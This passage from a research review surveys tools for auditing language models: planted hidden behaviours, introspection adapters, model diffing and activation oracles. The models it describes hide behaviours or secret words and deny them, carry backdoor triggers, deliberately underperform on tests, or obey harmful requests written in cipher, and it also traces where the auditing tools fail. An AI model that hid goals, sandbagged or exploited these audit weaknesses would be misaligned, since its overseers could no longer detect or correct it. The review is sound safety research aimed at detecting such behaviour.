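Integrated training is meant to be closer to how a natural behaviour might arise. OLMo's developers published all their training data, so Szablewski and colleagues could take the model from before its preference-training stage and rerun that stage with modified data. They altered or added less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 pairs of replies. For the Italian preference, they rewrote the better reply in existing pairs about food to favour Italian dishes. The model learned this preference along with everything else in that stage, with no separate fine-tuning afterwards.

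This made the behaviours harder to read in most cases. With activation oracles and with steering, the integrated version scored essentially lowest or second-lowest for every behaviour and both underlying models. The one exception the researchers point out is the Italian preference under the logit lens, where the integrated model scored highest. That score was only 2.4%, and it came from a middle layer where they found the readings for this behaviour no better than noise.

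The method covers only one stage of training, and the researchers expect behaviours from earlier stages to be even harder to detect. Someone still chose the behaviour and wrote examples of it. An integrated model is a more realistic planted case, but success on it would not show that a tool works on behaviours nobody chose.

The 96 imitation models are further evidence that the trace is not a property of the behaviour itself. The researchers made them by distillation, which meant having a planted model answer prompts and then training a clean model of the other type on its answers. The student models showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers did, but activation oracles exposed it in the students 16% of the time on average, compared with 41% for the trained organisms. Students of models trained on preference pairs were the hardest to read, at about 6%.

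Half of these students trained only on answers about the relevant subject, so their training was about as narrow as any in the suite. Narrowness therefore can't fully explain why the other models were easy to read. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the style of the original training text may also matter. Documents and conversations written to demonstrate a behaviour differ in style from what a model would normally write, and fine-tuning on them could leave traces of that style in the model. A student learns only from its teacher's ordinary-sounding answers, so it wouldn't pick up those traces. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it separately.

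All of these models are very small, and the behaviours are simple. The tools were also given a reference model without the behaviour, and they generally did worse without it. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many real models have no such natural reference. A developer could compare its model with an earlier version, but the difference would include everything else that changed in between.

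### Other side effects of planting

Some traces of planting a behaviour can be seen without looking inside the model. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from 2026, reports tests on three collections of models with planted behaviours, including AuditBench's. Most of the models did about as well as their originals on a standard test of general knowledge. But they were worse at following instructions and predicting web text, and nearly all had less coherent preferences.

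The most relevant finding for auditing is that some AuditBench models mention their training documents unprompted. The researchers sampled 18,584 replies from document-trained Qwen versions of the AuditBench models, without telling them that they were PRISM-4, the fictional model in those documents. About 15% of the replies mentioned PRISM-4 or the fictional institute that supposedly made it. In a sample of those replies, 41% were responses to prompts unrelated to AI, and about half of that 41% also described the model's hidden behaviour as an established fact. If the sample is representative, about 3% of all replies reveal the hidden behaviour when the prompt has nothing to do with AI, which an ordinary model with a bad habit wouldn't do.

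Arcadia Alignment also found that one AuditBench model often garbled or skipped the section where it is supposed to reason before answering. It used the section correctly only 56% of the time, while the original model always did. One of AuditBench's developers replied in the comments that they had trained the models without reasoning, using a special conversation format. This probably explains the reasoning failures, but not the leaks. The developer added that AuditBench's main results come from the Llama models, and that they hardly used the Qwen ones. Arcadia Alignment measured the leaks in Qwen models, but the Llama models may well have the same problem, since text completion exposed their document-trained behaviours so often.

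Another commenter found the evidence of general damage weak. The drop on the general-knowledge test was small, a model trained to answer poetically should naturally follow precise instructions less well, and predicting web text is a poor measure of a chat model's quality. In the commenter's view, the models are about as good at being assistants as anyone should expect, but their planted behaviours are more conspicuous than is ideal for testing auditors. The commenter said this conspicuousness matters for building harder auditing games, but not for research on extreme characters or on how narrow bad advice leads to broad misbehaviour.

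The short post *Three types of model organism* makes a similar distinction between purposes. Some organisms make a problem as hard as possible in order to stress-test a safety technique, and others show that a failure could plausibly emerge from realistic training. In a third kind, researchers simply plant the property they want to study. A model that readily repeats its training documents could still be useful for studying what a scheming model does once it has a goal, but it is much less suitable for estimating how often an auditor would detect a real scheming model or for teaching an auditor what to look for.

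### What an assistant might learn from these models

Suppose a developer wants an interpretability assistant to learn how to work out what a model does and why, and trains it by rewarding it for correctly naming the behaviour planted in a model. Training reinforces whatever earns the reward, and in models like these the assistant may only need to look for signs of recent narrow training and name the subject. The agent that scored 2 or more on 82% of organisms did so without asking the models any questions. A reward for naming the general subject would reinforce that shortcut almost as strongly as a real investigation.

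This is an inference from how readable the models are. Minder and colleagues and Szablewski and colleagues tested existing tools and investigators, and neither group trained an assistant on planted models. If the inference is right, the assistant would improve on new planted models made in the same way, but much less on natural behaviours. If every training case had something to find, the assistant would also have learned always to name a subject. It might then confidently name one for a model that had no narrow training, which would be worse than finding nothing.

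An assistant that works only by conversation could learn a similar shortcut, which is to have models continue half-finished documents until PRISM-4 comes up. This would work very well on some AuditBench models but would be useless elsewhere.

The problem may be manageable. Rewarding specific details would make the shortcut less effective, since even with the readings and a few questions the agent reached a score of 4 on only 30% of organisms. Training on models made in many different ways would make it harder to rely on any one kind of trace. Recognising narrow training is a different skill from explaining a habit that emerged from broad training, but it is still useful, because companies fine-tune models for narrow purposes and someone could use the same methods to tamper with a model before passing it on.

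A developer could test for the shortcut using the models that Szablewski and colleagues released. They could train an assistant on the models fine-tuned in the usual ways, then compare its improvement on new models of that kind with its improvement on integrated and distilled models that show the same behaviours equally often. If most of the improvement disappeared on the integrated and distilled models, the assistant had probably learned to recognise the planting method. But the suite contains only three behaviours, so the developer would need to add many more to stop the assistant from memorising the answers.

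## Models trained on planted changes to report what changed

Planted changes can serve as training data as well as tests. Researchers usually fine-tune many versions of one model, record what each version learned, and train a single adapter that gets all of them to report it. They then attach the adapter to versions not used to train it. They can directly measure how well skill learned on planted behaviour carries over by testing how far these versions can differ from the training cases before the reports become inaccurate.

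### One kind of change at a time

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their version of this recipe diff interpretation tuning. For each of five small models, they made 4,760 fine-tuned versions, each with its own hidden topic. One version, for example, brings up basketball, but only when the user's message starts with a code containing three particular digits. They trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and kept 100 for testing. The question was always "What topic were you trained on?", and training adjusted the adapter $A$ to make the right answers more probable:

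$$\min_A\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{M_i\oplus A}(y_i\mid q)$$

Here $M_i$ is a fine-tuned version, $y_i$ is its topic, $q$ is the question, and $M_i\oplus A$ is that version with the adapter attached. Because the question is always the same, the adapted model can get the topic only from the changes made by fine-tuning.

A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, answers about new topics averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when the same question was asked without it. The researchers also asked each version 20 ordinary questions and had another model guess the topic from the replies. Those guesses averaged 1.38, or 4.73 when the secret code was added to each question, so the adapter did as well as a method that relied on having the code. The adapter's average was 3.24 with 72 training versions and levelled off at around 1,000 versions.

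Changing the trigger to an invisible character barely lowered the scores, but the method used to plant the topic mattered more. All the training versions had learned their topic through a tiny adapter. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead, the score stayed at 4.58 on Gemma3-4B but fell to 2.75 on Qwen3-4B. The Qwen models had still learned the topic, since asking them 20 questions with the code exposed it about as well as before.

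The topic adapter failed almost completely on a different kind of change. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned more models, each on 100 tellings of one invented news event, then trained a second adapter to give the headline. This news adapter averaged 4.22 on new events, though asking a model for a short news story and summarising the result scored 3.65. The topic adapter averaged 1.25 on the news models, compared with 1.00 for no adapter. Training had raised its score by 3.55 on new topics but by only 0.25 on news, so about 7% of the gain carried over. Both kinds of change were planted in the same original model with narrow synthetic text. The researchers attribute the failure to a lack of variety in their training data.

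They also trained an adapter to name the trigger code instead of the topic, and it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of the five models. Their explanation, which they call partly speculative, is that a model can find its hidden topic by starting to behave in the hidden way, but to find the trigger it would have to run its own trigger detector backwards. Similarly, if a program checks a password against a scrambled copy, you can easily see what it does with a correct password but can't easily work out the password itself. This failure matters for "why" questions because the trigger causes the basketball remarks in any particular reply.

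### More kinds of planted behaviour

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used the same basic method but varied the planted changes. They built 682 training models in eight categories, most of them from Llama-3.3-70B. Some play a harmful role, such as an adviser who downplays fire risks. Others have a quirk that appears only after a trigger, follow a crude rule such as always choosing the cheapest home, or answer certain questions correctly only when given a password. Because narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces, they removed some of the easy clues, for instance by mixing in ordinary chat and adding examples where a false trigger has no effect. After the first round of training, they collected the adapter's reports on models they had held back and trained it to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.

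With this adapter as a tool, AuditBench's investigator agent found the hidden behaviour in 59% of audits. The AuditBench models had different behaviours from the training models, and most were made differently, so the skill did transfer between planted cases. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool. But their comparison seems to leave out scaffolded text completion, for which Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be only about one percentage point.

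Training on more categories of behaviour helped much less on AuditBench than on new behaviours from the training categories. In experiments on Qwen3-14B, going from one category to seven raised the rate of correct reports on those new behaviours from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped improving. Model size may partly explain the low rate, because the Llama adapters gave correct reports on AuditBench models far more often.

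The most informative test for "why" questions used a copy of the model from Anthropic's first auditing game, which has 52 unusual behaviours, all meant to earn high scores from reward models. When asked 100 general questions, the model reported 16 of the behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. It never reported the aim behind them. The training labels were short descriptions of behaviour, one per model, so the adapter had little training in naming a cause that unites many behaviours. A similar gap appeared in nine models that Shenoy and colleagues had trained to obey harmful requests written in cipher. The models often reported that they would comply with harmful requests, but they didn't mention the cipher.

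### Reports borrowed from the training set

When the adapter is wrong, it tends to name a behaviour from its training set. Two models from Taylor and colleagues' auditing game deliberately underperform on tests. With the adapter, 33.0% of their replies claimed some form of underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that have no such behaviour. But a typical claim was that the model would get current-events questions wrong unless it received a password, which is a pattern from the training set. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may reflect an incidental similarity between these models and their own underperforming ones. They also had no harmless Llama models for comparison.

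The choice of training models also affects what the adapter reports. In one comparison, adding models that play harmless experts cut correct reports on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that so many harmless examples biased the adapter toward reporting harmless behaviour. If so, the adapter partly learns which answers are likely, and that depends on what the developer chooses to plant.

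There is also evidence that the adapter reads real information inside the models. Adding a single fixed vector at one layer of Qwen3-14B more than doubled the rate of correct reports. One vector can't contain much knowledge about hundreds of behaviours, so the fine-tuned models probably already had the information, and training mainly got them to state it. That would help explain why the method works on models made in other ways. It also suggests that models may be less able to report behaviours that ordinary training has left less prominent.

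One experiment comes close to testing this. Shenoy and colleagues started with two AuditBench models and trained a new adapter on further fine-tuned versions of each, so the AuditBench behaviour was always present but never appeared in the labels. The adapted models reported it 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers planted the same behaviours after training the adapter. The difference is large, but it is surprising that the models reported the behaviour at all, since the adapter could easily have learned to ignore whatever its training models had in common.

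### An adapter for each audited model

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, by Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), avoids the need for transfer by training a new adapter for each audited model. The method requires the model's fine-tuning data but no description of what the model learned. It first computes a behaviour direction, the average difference between the model's activations on its fine-tuning prompts and on neutral prompts. It then trains the adapter to keep the model's activations close to this direction while the model generates text about itself.

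The training text consists of 37 general prompts, such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?", each with the opening of a reply. None mentions a particular behaviour. The training objective adds three penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}\max\big(0,\;0.2-\cos(h_\ell,v_\ell)\big)+\frac{10}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}\max\big(0,\;\tau_\ell-\cos(h_\ell,s_\ell)\big)$$

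$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary penalty for failing to predict the training text, and it keeps the model answering in normal sentences. In the second term, $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $v_\ell$ is the behaviour direction. The cosine measures how closely the two align, and the penalty disappears once the cosine reaches 0.2. On its own, this term can make the model perform the behaviour instead of reporting it, for instance by replying in French when it should say that it sometimes replies in French. The third term prevents this with another direction, $s_\ell$, which separates plain English descriptions of a style from text written in that style. It applies only when the activation's alignment with $s_\ell$ falls below a threshold $\tau_\ell$. Removing any of the three terms ruined the reports, as did replacing the behaviour direction with a random one.

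Kutsyk and Zieliński compared this method with a published introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, one of them a control with nothing hidden. They asked each model 100 questions five times and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers named the behaviour. The new method's average hit rate was 0.66, and the introspection adapter's was 0.39. Wrong claims about distinctive behaviours made up 29% of the new method's answers and 59% of the introspection adapter's.

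The introspection adapter's results were erratic, with a score of 1.00 on a model that inserts French phrases and 0.00 on one that switches to French entirely. When the researchers planted the French-phrase habit again using a larger adapter on fewer layers, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.10, and putting back the missing layers didn't help. Szablewski and colleagues had found other tools just as sensitive to how a model was trained, and the introspection adapter is still sensitive to this after training on hundreds of models with planted behaviors.

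The comparison isn't quite even, because an auditor with the fine-tuning data could read it. Kutsyk and Zieliński therefore included three models that generalise beyond their data. One, for example, was trained only on false trivia answers, but under some conditions it gives false answers to direct questions of any kind. A judge model classed 420 of the 500 reports on this model as correctly describing the general habit, while the introspection adapter produced no such reports. Independent raters agreed with only about 30% of the judge's "general" labels across the three models, so the true number is probably much lower than 420. These models only partly test unplanned behaviour. Nobody wrote the general habit into the data, but the researchers chose these datasets because earlier work had already shown what they do to a model.

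### Changes nobody designed

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, come closest to testing reports on natural changes. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and asked whether each had become more or less willing to comply with harmful requests. Some of their makers may have intended this, but many of the shifts are presumably side effects.

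Fine-tuning doesn't come with a description of its side effects, so the researchers had to measure them. They gave every model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, had a judge score each reply from 1 to 5 for compliance, and subtracted the original model's average in each category from the fine-tuned model's. They then trained an adapter to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither. They also designed an adapter that receives the original model's output and what fine-tuning added to it as separate inputs at each layer, which makes the change easier to pick out.

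When both the models and the categories were new, their adapter gave the right direction 56.3% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 51.9% for Gemma3-12B. Always giving the most common answer from the training set would have scored 48.4% and 51.0%, and an ordinary introspection adapter trained on the same labels scored below that baseline on both models. Weighting the three answers equally makes the result more favourable on Qwen but puts their adapter below random guessing on Gemma. Their adapter did better when only the models or only the categories were new, though a simple classifier reading the same activations was often competitive.

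These adapters learned from measured shifts in other public models, so the experiment doesn't test whether practice on planted changes carries over to natural ones. The table orders all the tests roughly by distance from the training cases. The scores are on different scales, so each can be compared only with the figure beside it.

| Method and training cases | What was new in the test | Score | Comparison |
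|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific self-reports: the audited model's own data | Nothing; each model gets its own adapter | 0.66 | 0.39 with an introspection adapter |
| Diff interpretation tuning: hidden topics | Topics | 4.76 out of 5 | 1.21 without the adapter |
| The same | Topics and type of trigger | 4.58–4.66 out of 5 | 1.19–1.23 without the adapter |
| Introspection adapter: seven categories (Qwen3-14B) | Behaviours from the same categories | 64.4% | Under 10% without the adapter |
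| Introspection adapter: published Qwen3-14B version | Fine-tuning settings, for a familiar kind of behaviour | 0.10 | 1.00 with the usual settings |
| Diff interpretation tuning: hidden topics | Topics, planted by changing all the weights | 2.75 (Qwen), 4.58 (Gemma) | 1.13, 1.08 without the adapter |
| Introspection adapter: six categories (Llama 70B) | AuditBench behaviours, planting methods and secrecy training | 59%, used by an agent | 53–58% for the next-best tool |
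| The same | Obeying harmful requests in cipher | 57.8%, with five guesses | None |
| The same | Many behaviours with one aim | 16 of 52; aim never reported | 2 of 52 without the adapter |
| Introspection adapter: seven categories (Llama 70B) | Underperforming models from an auditing game | 33.0% | 15.8% on other models |
| Introspection adapter: two categories | Behaviour already in the original model | 8%, 10% | 22%, 26% if planted later |
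| Diff interpretation tuning: hidden topics | A different kind of change (news events) | 1.25 out of 5 | 1.00 without the adapter |
| Yoshida's adapter: measured shifts, not planted ones | Public models and safety categories | 56.3% (Qwen), 51.9% (Gemma) | 48.4%, 51.0% for the commonest answer |

Each adapter in the table fits only the model it was trained on, so none was transferred to another model family. But Kutsyk and Zieliński repeated their whole procedure on Gemma-4-12B and got similar results on four behaviours.

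### Why natural changes are hard to score

No published test seems to have scored an adapter trained on planted changes against a change nobody designed. Shenoy and colleagues did attach their adapter to the original model, which had nothing planted in it. Many of the resulting reports were clearly false, because they described behaviours from the adapter's training set. The rest are harder to judge, because nobody has a list of the model's real tendencies.

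Measuring shifts identifies only some of the changes in a model. If an adapter reports that a fine-tuned model has become more flattering, a benchmark of harmful requests can't show whether that is true. Yoshida and colleagues also scored longer written reports against ten reference summaries that a language model wrote after comparing the two models' replies. Adapters improved these reports in every setting, but the references can describe only differences that appeared on the chosen prompts and that the summarising model noticed.

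Benchmarks for written descriptions of how a model has changed are still at an early stage. *Diff Mining* (2026), which looks for changes in a model's next-token probabilities, reuses the planted models and graded agent of Minder and colleagues. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found no established criteria and proposed judging descriptions by how well they generalise and how interesting and abstract they are. Such criteria could help rank descriptions of natural changes, but a description might do well on all three and still miss the most important change.

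A better test is already possible. An introspection adapter trained on planted behaviours is available for Qwen3-14B, and Yoshida and colleagues have measured safety shifts in public fine-tunes of the same model. Someone could attach the adapter to those fine-tunes and count how often its reports match the measured shifts and how often it reports a shift where there was none. Even a good result would show only that the adapter can report what changed. To find out why a customer-support dataset weakened a model's refusals, for example, researchers would need another experiment, such as repeating the fine-tuning without the suspect conversations.

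## Activation oracles: from recovering text to answering questions about a model

An activation oracle can learn from a single unaltered model, whereas introspection adapters learn from hundreds of models with planted behaviours. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained oracles on questions that could be answered from the surrounding text or an existing label. When asked about models fine-tuned to keep secrets, the oracles often beat methods designed for such cases. This is the strongest evidence that practice on checkable questions can produce a skill that extends well beyond them. But when other researchers asked the same kind of oracle how an unaltered model was reasoning, the answers were mostly vague or wrong.

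### How an oracle takes in activations

An oracle usually starts as a copy of the target model. Researchers run the target on some text, such as a film review, and record its activations at one or more tokens. They then write the oracle a prompt containing the number of the layer they recorded from, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as whether the review is positive. Near the start of the oracle's processing, they add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder:

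$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's activation at placeholder $i$, and $v_i$ is the activation from the target. The scaling gives the added vector the same norm as the activation already there, so inputs from different layers have similar strength. An earlier method replaced the placeholder's activation. When Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tried that at the same layer, the activations grew 100,000-fold during training, so they switched to adding the target's activation instead.

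Training changes only an adapter, and for Qwen3-8B it took about ten hours on one GPU. The researchers also trained oracles for Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, using a somewhat different procedure for the Claude model.

### A million questions with known answers

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds.

| Training task | Examples | Where the answer comes from |
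|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | The text itself |
| Yes/no questions about a text | 336,000 | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Questions about a system prompt | 64,000 | A model that could read the system prompt |

In the first task, the oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and has to write the words just before or after it. Any document can supply examples, so this task is easy to scale up. In the second, the oracle answers yes/no questions, such as whether a statement is true or whether a sentence is in the present tense. In the third, the target model is given a system prompt (standing instructions from a developer), such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. The oracle then answers questions about the target's character from activations recorded during the conversation.

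None of these examples asks why the target did something, and none uses a fine-tuned target.

### Secrets in fine-tuned models

Three of the four auditing tests use models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models each give hints about a secret word but never say it. The researchers demanded the word, recorded each model's activations, and asked the oracle "What is the secret word in this text?" It answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a model follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. In the third, the models had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it, and the oracle again beat the earlier interpretability methods.

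Methods that don't use the target's internals did worse than the oracle on two of these tests, but better on the encoded instruction. In the best of these methods, the researchers started the user's next message with words like "The secret is" and let the target finish it.

The fourth test was a model diffing task with six models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. The oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, a kind of input it had never seen in training. An agent then used the oracle's descriptions to work out what the fine-tuning was about. The average score was about 2 out of 5, the same as for Minder and colleagues' method, which needs separate tuning for each task. A score of 2 meant identifying the subject without noticing that the advice was bad. The researchers doubt that higher scores were possible, because most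 of the models behaved normally outside their subject. But the models still gave bad advice within it, so an auditor could in principle have noticed more.

### What varied training added

The researchers also trained oracles on parts of the data, starting with the system-prompt questions, then adding the yes/no questions, and then text prediction. The full mixture gave the best result in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, they compared two training sets of 400,000 examples for Qwen3-8B. The oracle trained on all three tasks did better on most measures than the one trained on only the two question-answering tasks, even though its training set contained far fewer questions. Training on the full million examples gave the best results.

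Varied training helped more on some target models and tests than on others. On the three secret-keeping tests, which used Gemma and Llama models, oracles trained only on system-prompt questions did about as well as the best earlier interpretability methods. On Qwen3-8B, such oracles did poorly at finding secret words until the researchers added the other training tasks. Training on questions about sparse-autoencoder features made an oracle much better at describing those features, but improved its audit results little or not at all, and sometimes made them slightly worse.

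Karvonen, Chua and colleagues conclude that diversified training "imparts a general capability to verbalize information about LLM activations". The results support this fairly well, since the oracles' training included no activations from fine-tuned models and the secret words appeared nowhere in the text. But verbalizing information from an activation is only part of explaining a model's behaviour. The wording of the questions also made the task much easier, because asking for "the secret word" reveals that there is one.

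The researchers also made choices that an auditor without an answer key couldn't make as well. They wrote two versions of each secret-keeping question and used the one that scored better on separate validation prompts. Taking activations from a single well-chosen token improved the secret-word results, while using a later layer lowered all three secret-keeping scores. Every test also used a planted behaviour, which is a significant limitation because how a behaviour is planted can greatly affect what an oracle reads.

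### Correct answers that don't come from the target's state

A correct answer from an oracle doesn't prove that it found the answer in the target's internal state. The oracle may instead have used text inversion, recovering the words near the recorded activation and working out the answer from them. It was trained on 600,000 examples of nearly this task. For example, if the target has just written about modular arithmetic and the oracle answers that the target is unsure about modular arithmetic, a person could have made the same guess from the text.

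The oracle may also answer from its own knowledge. It is a capable language model, usually a copy of the target, so it can often answer well without using the activations.

An oracle could also make an inference that the target model hasn't made, and this error is harder to detect. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a summary of the same work, gives the example of a model that represents several facts about its user but hasn't inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle could infer this from those facts. Its answer would be true of the user and based on the activations, but wrong about what the target had inferred.

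Planted secrets protect against the first two problems. In PersonaQA, a test by Millicent Li and colleagues, researchers fine-tune a model on facts about invented people, such as each person's favourite sport. The prompt contains only a name, so recovering the text doesn't help, and the oracle comes from the original model, which never learned the facts. On a version made by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, oracles for the three open models got about 14% of answers right, compared with about 5% without oracle training. The Claude oracle got 35% right, but did no better with the full training mixture than with part of it.

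These scores are low, but nobody knows how high they could be. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly, but scored only about 55% on yes/no questions about the same facts, barely better than guessing, so the facts may be only weakly represented in the models' activations.

### Asking about an unaltered model's reasoning

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the released Qwen3 oracles on unaltered models. They mostly asked about the target's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. About half of the oracle's answers were too general to be useful. "The model is uncertain about its calculations", for example, fits almost any maths problem. More specific answers were often wrong. When the target was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan,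 the oracle described it as considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

Their clearest test of text inversion used pairs of puzzles, one complete and one missing a key fact. For example, the complete puzzle might give the length and width of a swimming pool, while the incomplete one gave only its area. The researchers copied neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the target's reasoning about the complete puzzle into its reasoning about the incomplete one, so the oracle received activations from the same words in both contexts.

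The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing and 57% when something was. The rate rose to 78% only when the target wrote its own text about the incomplete puzzle, and that text could have hinted at the gap. The oracle identified what was missing at most once.

Another test comes closer to a real "why" question. Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "Wait", and then check it or change course. The researchers found about 2,300 places where this happened and asked the oracle what the target model was uncertain about, what information it lacked and what alternatives it was considering. About 10% of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific. After the researchers removed cases that another language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

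They then edited the reasoning before some of these turns so that the target backtracked for a different reason, but kept the words at the recorded position the same. In one case, the target had checked that 17 × 23 = 391 using an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked only the last digit. The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to digits beyond the last one, but the edited text mentioned the "units digit" just before the recorded position. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 edited cases, and in all 8 it repeated a keyword from the nearby text.

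The third case used censored topics. Qwen models have knowledge of events such as the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square, but often give false or evasive answers about them. The oracle could detect that a target was withholding something, but as a copy of Qwen it already had the same knowledge. The researchers therefore ran it again without any activations. On nine questions, three for each of three topics, it detected censorship 7 times without activations and 5 times with them. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation also detected it 5 times. Oracle training had apparently weakened the model's own tendency to censor, so its more candid answers did not show that it was reading the target. The later conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that future studies routinely include tasks on which recovering the text doesn't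 help and a run without activations.

Oracles had some success. When the researchers added a faint pirate-themed vector to a model's activations, the oracle mentioned the sea and adventure before a reader could see any change in the output. Detecting an added vector is similar to detecting the constant shift that narrow fine-tuning leaves behind, which may explain why oracles do so well on planted behaviours. The oracle also did better when choosing among four possible reasons for backtracking, scoring 66% compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the words at the recorded position. But there were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

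### When a failure is hard to interpret

An oracle can also fail because the information isn't in the activations it received. In the puzzle test, nobody showed that the target still represented the missing dimension while it processed a phrase like "That means we only need to". So although the test is good evidence that the oracle's successes on the puzzles didn't depend on the target's state, it is weaker evidence that a better oracle could have recovered more from the same activations.

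One way to find out is to train a probe, a small classifier that detects one property from the activations. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used probes to test whether eight models with planted goals were lying when they denied having them. The probes did poorly on one model, which had been trained to underperform at maths (AUROC 0.63), but their score rose to 0.93 when the prompt included an example of the hidden behaviour. Together with evidence from activation oracles, this suggests that the model may not have represented the goal without the example, so a tool that found no lie there could have been right.

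An oracle's results also depend on how researchers supply activations and score its answers. Jakkli and colleagues tested whether an oracle could detect that a target model had changed its answer to please the user, and reported an AUROC of at most 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, though they tested it on its own training data. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes such results largely to Qwen oracles' habit of answering "no". On that paper's version of the task, the original type of oracle had an accuracy of only 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. The habit may not fully explain Jakkli and colleagues' result, since they also used AUROC, but it would have lowered their score if they calculated AUROC from the written answers instead of the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

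Bauer and colleagues also found that an oracle needs more than a few activations to explain backtracking. With only the last token's activation, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness. With activations from the last 50 tokens, it averaged 2.10 and did better than the target model did when answering the same question from the full text. Jakkli and colleagues had used only about half a dozen tokens, which probably made their test harder than necessary.

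### Training better oracles

Bauer and colleagues changed the training in four ways. They used text the target had written, took activations from five neighbouring layers, added the activations at greater strength, and replaced the system-prompt questions. The new questions helped most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them by splitting a target's chain of thought in two and asking about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The answer came from the second part. This is a promising way to get answer keys from natural behaviour, although it covers only what the model does next and not why.

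On AObench, a new set of tests on which guessing scores zero, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. The score for specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The new questions at first led to more invented details, which the researchers attribute to the oracle making more specific claims, but each later change reduced them. The improved oracle also did substantially better on a test like the puzzle experiment, in which the same words appear in different contexts. Bauer and colleagues still describe the gains in capability as marginal and consider the oracles mainly more pleasant to use.

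Asking the same question several times also helps. On the secret-word test, a single answer from the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least 8 of 10 answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left just 19.4% of the cases. Agreement can filter out random guesses but not consistent mistakes. For example, when Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the results of sums, it repeatedly answered 10 or 12 whatever the problem.

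Bauer and colleagues also tried rewarding oracles for specific, plausible answers, using a language model as the judge. Scores improved on some tests and fell on others, and the judge did not reliably separate good answers from bad ones even with detailed instructions. When they trained oracles on narrow tasks with known answers, the oracles matched simple probes but never clearly beat them. An oracle's main advantage over a probe is therefore that it can answer questions for which nobody has labelled examples, but the answers to those questions are also the hardest to check.

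A later comparison suggests that reading the text is still hard to outperform. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested an oracle from Transluce, a research organisation, on five kinds of misbehaviour by an ordinary Qwen model, such as flattering users or claiming to have run code. The oracle's average AUROC was 0.796, compared with 0.828 for a stronger language model that read only the conversation and 0.776 for asking the Qwen model about its own behaviour. These behaviours are natural, but many leave clues in the conversation, so the comparison is weaker evidence about cases where the relevant information never appears in the text.

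### Learning not to report what is always there

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that more training on a particular model can make an oracle worse at reading that model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. Every oracle had the same training questions and answers, so their training differed only in which model the activations came from.

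An oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the hidden word 94% of the time when reading models that gave hints and had trained only on the word game. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different hidden word, and 35% for oracles trained on a copy with the same hidden word. In a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on a "moon" copy did the reverse. All the oracles did worse on models trained to refuse questions about their word, and the gaps between oracles were smaller there.

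The information had still reached the oracles. A probe could identify the hidden word from an oracle's own late-layer activations far more often than chance, even when the oracle didn't name it. Removing the adapter's changes from layers 18 to 23 partly restored the probability of the right word. The oracle probably learned to leave traces of the word out of its answers because they were present throughout training but never helped with any question. Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapters showed a similar weakness when all their training models shared a behaviour that the labels never mentioned.

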